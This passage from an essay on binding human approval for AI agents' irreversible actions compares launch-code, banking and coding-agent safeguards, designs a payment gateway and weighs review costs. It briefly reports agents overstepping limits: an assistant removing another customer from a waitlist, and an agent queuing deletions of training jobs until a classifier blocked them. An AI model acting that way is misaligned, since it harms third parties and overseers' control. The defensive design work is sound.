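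Small tests can also mislead. A reviewer who misses one in ten bad requests has a 12 percent chance of catching all 20 in a test.

### Five systems compared

The table applies the criteria to five systems. For the missiles, the approver is the headquarters that sends the launch order. The coding-agent column describes a manual permission prompt, not the newer modes in which another model decides. "Unknown" means the public evidence is inconclusive.

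| Criterion | Minuteman before 1977 | Minuteman after 1977 | Citibank payment, 2020 | Typical coding-agent prompt | EU two-person confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing by default | By rule only | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the action triggers a prompt | Yes, by law |
| 2. Something missing | No: crews had the code | Yes, but headquarters can supply it without the President | Yes: three approvals | No: the program has the user's access | Not required |
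| 3. Every route covered | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No: some actions avoid the prompt | By rule only |
| 4. Exact and expiring | No: the code stayed in the launch centre | Unknown | Exact; expiry unknown | Varies by product | One match; no expiry specified |
| 5. Trusted display | Unknown | Unknown | Partly: the warning had no amount | Partly: the command but not its effects | Not specified |
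| 6. Independence | Weak: two officers in one room could act without headquarters | Crew and headquarters are separate; the rest is unknown | Weak: all three shared a false belief | Weak: one user, who wants the task done | Partly: one of the two may be the operator |
| 7. Time, competence, freedom | Minutes in an attack; the rest is unknown | Minutes in an attack; the rest is unknown | They misunderstood the software; the rest is unknown | Free to refuse; time and competence vary | Competence, training and authority, but no minimum time |
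| 8. Narrow exceptions | No: some commanders had broad advance authority | Narrower over time; details secret | Unknown | No: users can turn prompts off | No: broad exception for police and borders |
| 9. Tested with bad requests | Unknown | Exercises take place; results unknown | Unknown | One published test: 13.6% refused | Not required |

The 1977 reform mainly changed the second row, and that was enough to stop a crew from launching on its own. The rule that two officers must watch each other had been less dependable. Blair writes that crews had been breaking the rule all along by sleeping on duty, and that the Air Force had knowingly ignored it.

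The Citibank payment met the first two criteria but still went wrong because nobody involved understood what they were approving. The EU column describes a legal minimum, so a careful organization could do much better.

How much each requirement matters depends on the rest of the system, so it would be a mistake to judge an authorization by how many it meets. An excellent display doesn't help a coding agent's user if the agent can avoid the prompt. A missing expiry date hardly matters when the executor acts within seconds of the approval.

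### A $40 million payment to a new supplier

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to pay its bills. A new supplier sends a contract and a $40 million invoice for equipment, and the agent proposes to pay it. The safeguards in this example all come from published designs, rules and recommendations. Dickinson Law reports that research for a brief in the Citibank appeal found five larger mistaken transfers since 2014, each of hundreds of millions of dollars.

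The agent cannot reach the bank directly. It sends the payee, account, amount and invoice number to a gateway that runs on a separate machine and holds the company's bank credential. For routine bills, the finance director can authorize the agent in advance. IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, does this for payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues an authorization that includes a maximum transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything beyond it.

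The manufacturer might similarly let its agent pay known suppliers up to $100,000. Kodathala and colleagues' design requires approval for a first payment to a new payee and for any payment above a threshold. The gateway also limits the number and total value of payments within a period, so splitting the $40 million into small instalments would not avoid the check.

The gateway suspends the payment and writes a description from its stored copy of the request. Two approvers see the amount, the supplier's name, the account and a note that the company has never paid this supplier. The bank can check whether the name matches the account, as new EU rules will require, but a match would not show that the supplier had delivered anything. The gateway hides the agent's argument for paying until each approver has formed a view.

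The treasurer compares the payment with the contract. Someone in purchasing checks the supplier's account details against records the agent did not provide, since the Australian Signals Directorate recommends confirming critical details against several sources. Neither requested the payment or knows the other's answer. Each writes down a reason and, if they approve, signs the gateway's exact request with a key on their own phone.

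Suppose two approvers each spend an hour reviewing a $40 million payment. If one such payment in 2,000 is mistaken or fraudulent and the company would lose the full amount, the average loss is $20,000 per payment. Approvers who catch half of the bad payments would then save an average of $10,000 for two hours of work. At the same error rate, reviewing a $400 invoice this carefully would save an average of ten cents.

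When both people approve, the gateway checks that their signatures match the stored request and have not expired, then uses the bank credential to send that payment. If the supplier has since sent a new account number, the approvals don't cover it and both people must decide again. Each approval works only once. If the connection fails during the payment, someone must find out whether the bank received the instruction before anyone approves another.

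Suppose the purchasing employee finds a different account number in the company's records and refuses. One refusal is enough to stop the payment, even if the treasurer has approved it. The gateway closes the request, merges any duplicates, and locks the agent out if it keeps asking after repeated refusals. If an approver is ill and doesn't answer, the payment stays on hold. A deputy can take over with recorded authority that covers this request and then ends. If the invoice was genuine, the supplier may charge a late fee or deliver the equipment late.

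The company can test this with a fake request that contains a wrong account number, which the gateway must discard even if the approvers accept it. The test would not reveal every weakness. For example, a convincing fake supplier could still get paid, because both approvers would see the true payee and amount and might both believe a forged contract.

### Which actions deserve the check?

The $40 million payment should have a binding check because nobody can reliably reverse it, a mistake would be severe, and the company makes few payments like it. Other actions usually need a different control.

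| Action | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, severe and rare | Binding human approval | Destroying the last backup |
| Never part of the agent's job | Prohibition | Changing its own permissions |
| Frequent, with small harms that add up | Cap | Customer refunds |
| Easy to undo if someone adds a delay or keeps a copy | Undo period | Deleting a test database |

Irreversibility alone is not a good enough reason to ask for human approval. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. But an office agent may send hundreds of emails a day, and a person who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them.

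The user may be the wrong person to authorize an action that affects someone else. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The user would have been a poor judge of that action because they gained from it. Preventing one customer's assistant from changing another customer's place in the booking system would have protected the other customer better than asking the user.

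Dayos, a business software company in IMDA's case studies, had to make these choices for its own IT help desk. It scored each kind of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the request. Its AI agent now handles 60 percent of requests without an engineer and needs an engineer's approval for 30 percent. Engineers do the other 10 percent themselves, including security changes.

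Dayos also audits a sample of the automated requests. It treats all of them as reversible, which is doubtful for access requests because an engineer can revoke someone's access but can't take back the information they have already read.

The right control can depend on where the agent is working. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, an agent needs approval to delete something in a development system and may not delete anything in a live system, though people still can. Similarly, the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to run it personally or leave auto mode.

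For harm that builds up, *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a framework for military agents, proposes an *irreversibility budget*. Each action *a* gets a score ι(*a*) between 0, for something fully reversible, and 1, for something that nobody can undo. The agent must stop and ask for new authorization when

ι(*a*₁) + ι(*a*₂) + … + ι(*a*ₙ) ≥ *B*

where *B* is the budget. If sending an outside email scores 0.05 and the budget is 1, the agent must stop after 20 emails.

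Whoever sets the scores strongly influences when a person gets to decide. The scores also measure only whether an action is reversible, so 20 harmless emails can use as much of the budget as one weapons release. Severe actions need their own approval no matter how much of the budget remains. In the framework, the agent keeps the running total, but it would be safer for a separate gateway to keep it.

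Huang and Zhou point out that sorting actions into broad categories blocks safe work, while very detailed categories are a burden to maintain. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. Log deletion is a good candidate for a binding check because agents seldom need to do it and an investigator may later need the logs.

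### Are binding checks too slow?

General Lemnitzer feared that a missing code could stop a crew from responding to an attack. But when communications work, the code adds almost no delay. Blair notes that a launch order, including the unlock code, is about the length of a tweet. Reaching the right people and letting them think takes up most of the time.

The cost of waiting for human approval depends on how much damage occurs in the meantime. Suppose malicious software is spreading through a company's network, and an AI agent proposes to wipe the infected servers. Wiping the wrong servers would cost $2 million, 5 percent of such proposals are wrong, and a human approver would catch half of those errors, so the check saves $50,000 on average. If the approver takes ten minutes and the attack does $50,000 of damage a minute, waiting costs $500,000, ten times what the check saves.

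Now suppose the agent may disconnect the servers without asking, which cuts the damage to $1,000 a minute. A ten-minute check then costs $10,000 and is worth having. Designers can often divide an emergency response this way, letting the agent take a reversible step immediately while the irreversible one waits for the check. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still recommended clear approval points for an agent's higher-risk activities.

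Software can also block an action much faster than a person can approve one. Anthropic reports that one of its own agents tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed AI training jobs. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A person can allow a blocked action later if it turns out to be sound.

Stopping is not always safe. Disconnecting a hospital's servers, for example, might cut doctors off from patient records. In a few emergencies, every option is irreversible and there is no time to ask a human, so it is hard to avoid giving the agent some authority in advance. A separate system should be able to verify the conditions for using that authority, such as a temperature above a set limit. They should not depend on the agent's own judgment that time has run out.

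Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing agents beforehand and reviewing their work afterwards cannot replace oversight while the agents are working. Nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, and a review of the output misses some errors. A later review also comes too late to prevent an irreversible action.

Competition is a harder objection, because a company that waits for approval may lose business to one that doesn't. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. These customers may have been more productive anyway, but interruptions surely slow people down.

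A short list of binding checks would preserve most of that gain. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and five of them need approval from two people, who each spend half an hour on every request. The reviews take five hours of staff time a day, the other 9,995 actions go ahead at full speed, and the agent can work on something else while a request waits.

The objection is strongest when the action that needs approval also decides who wins, as it might in a missile exchange. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organizations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature, but that advice is hard to follow if a rival ignores it. European payment law avoids the problem by requiring strong authentication from every bank it covers, so none can gain customers by dropping it. Armies have no such common rule, and governments have only just agreed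 to start drafting one for autonomous weapons.
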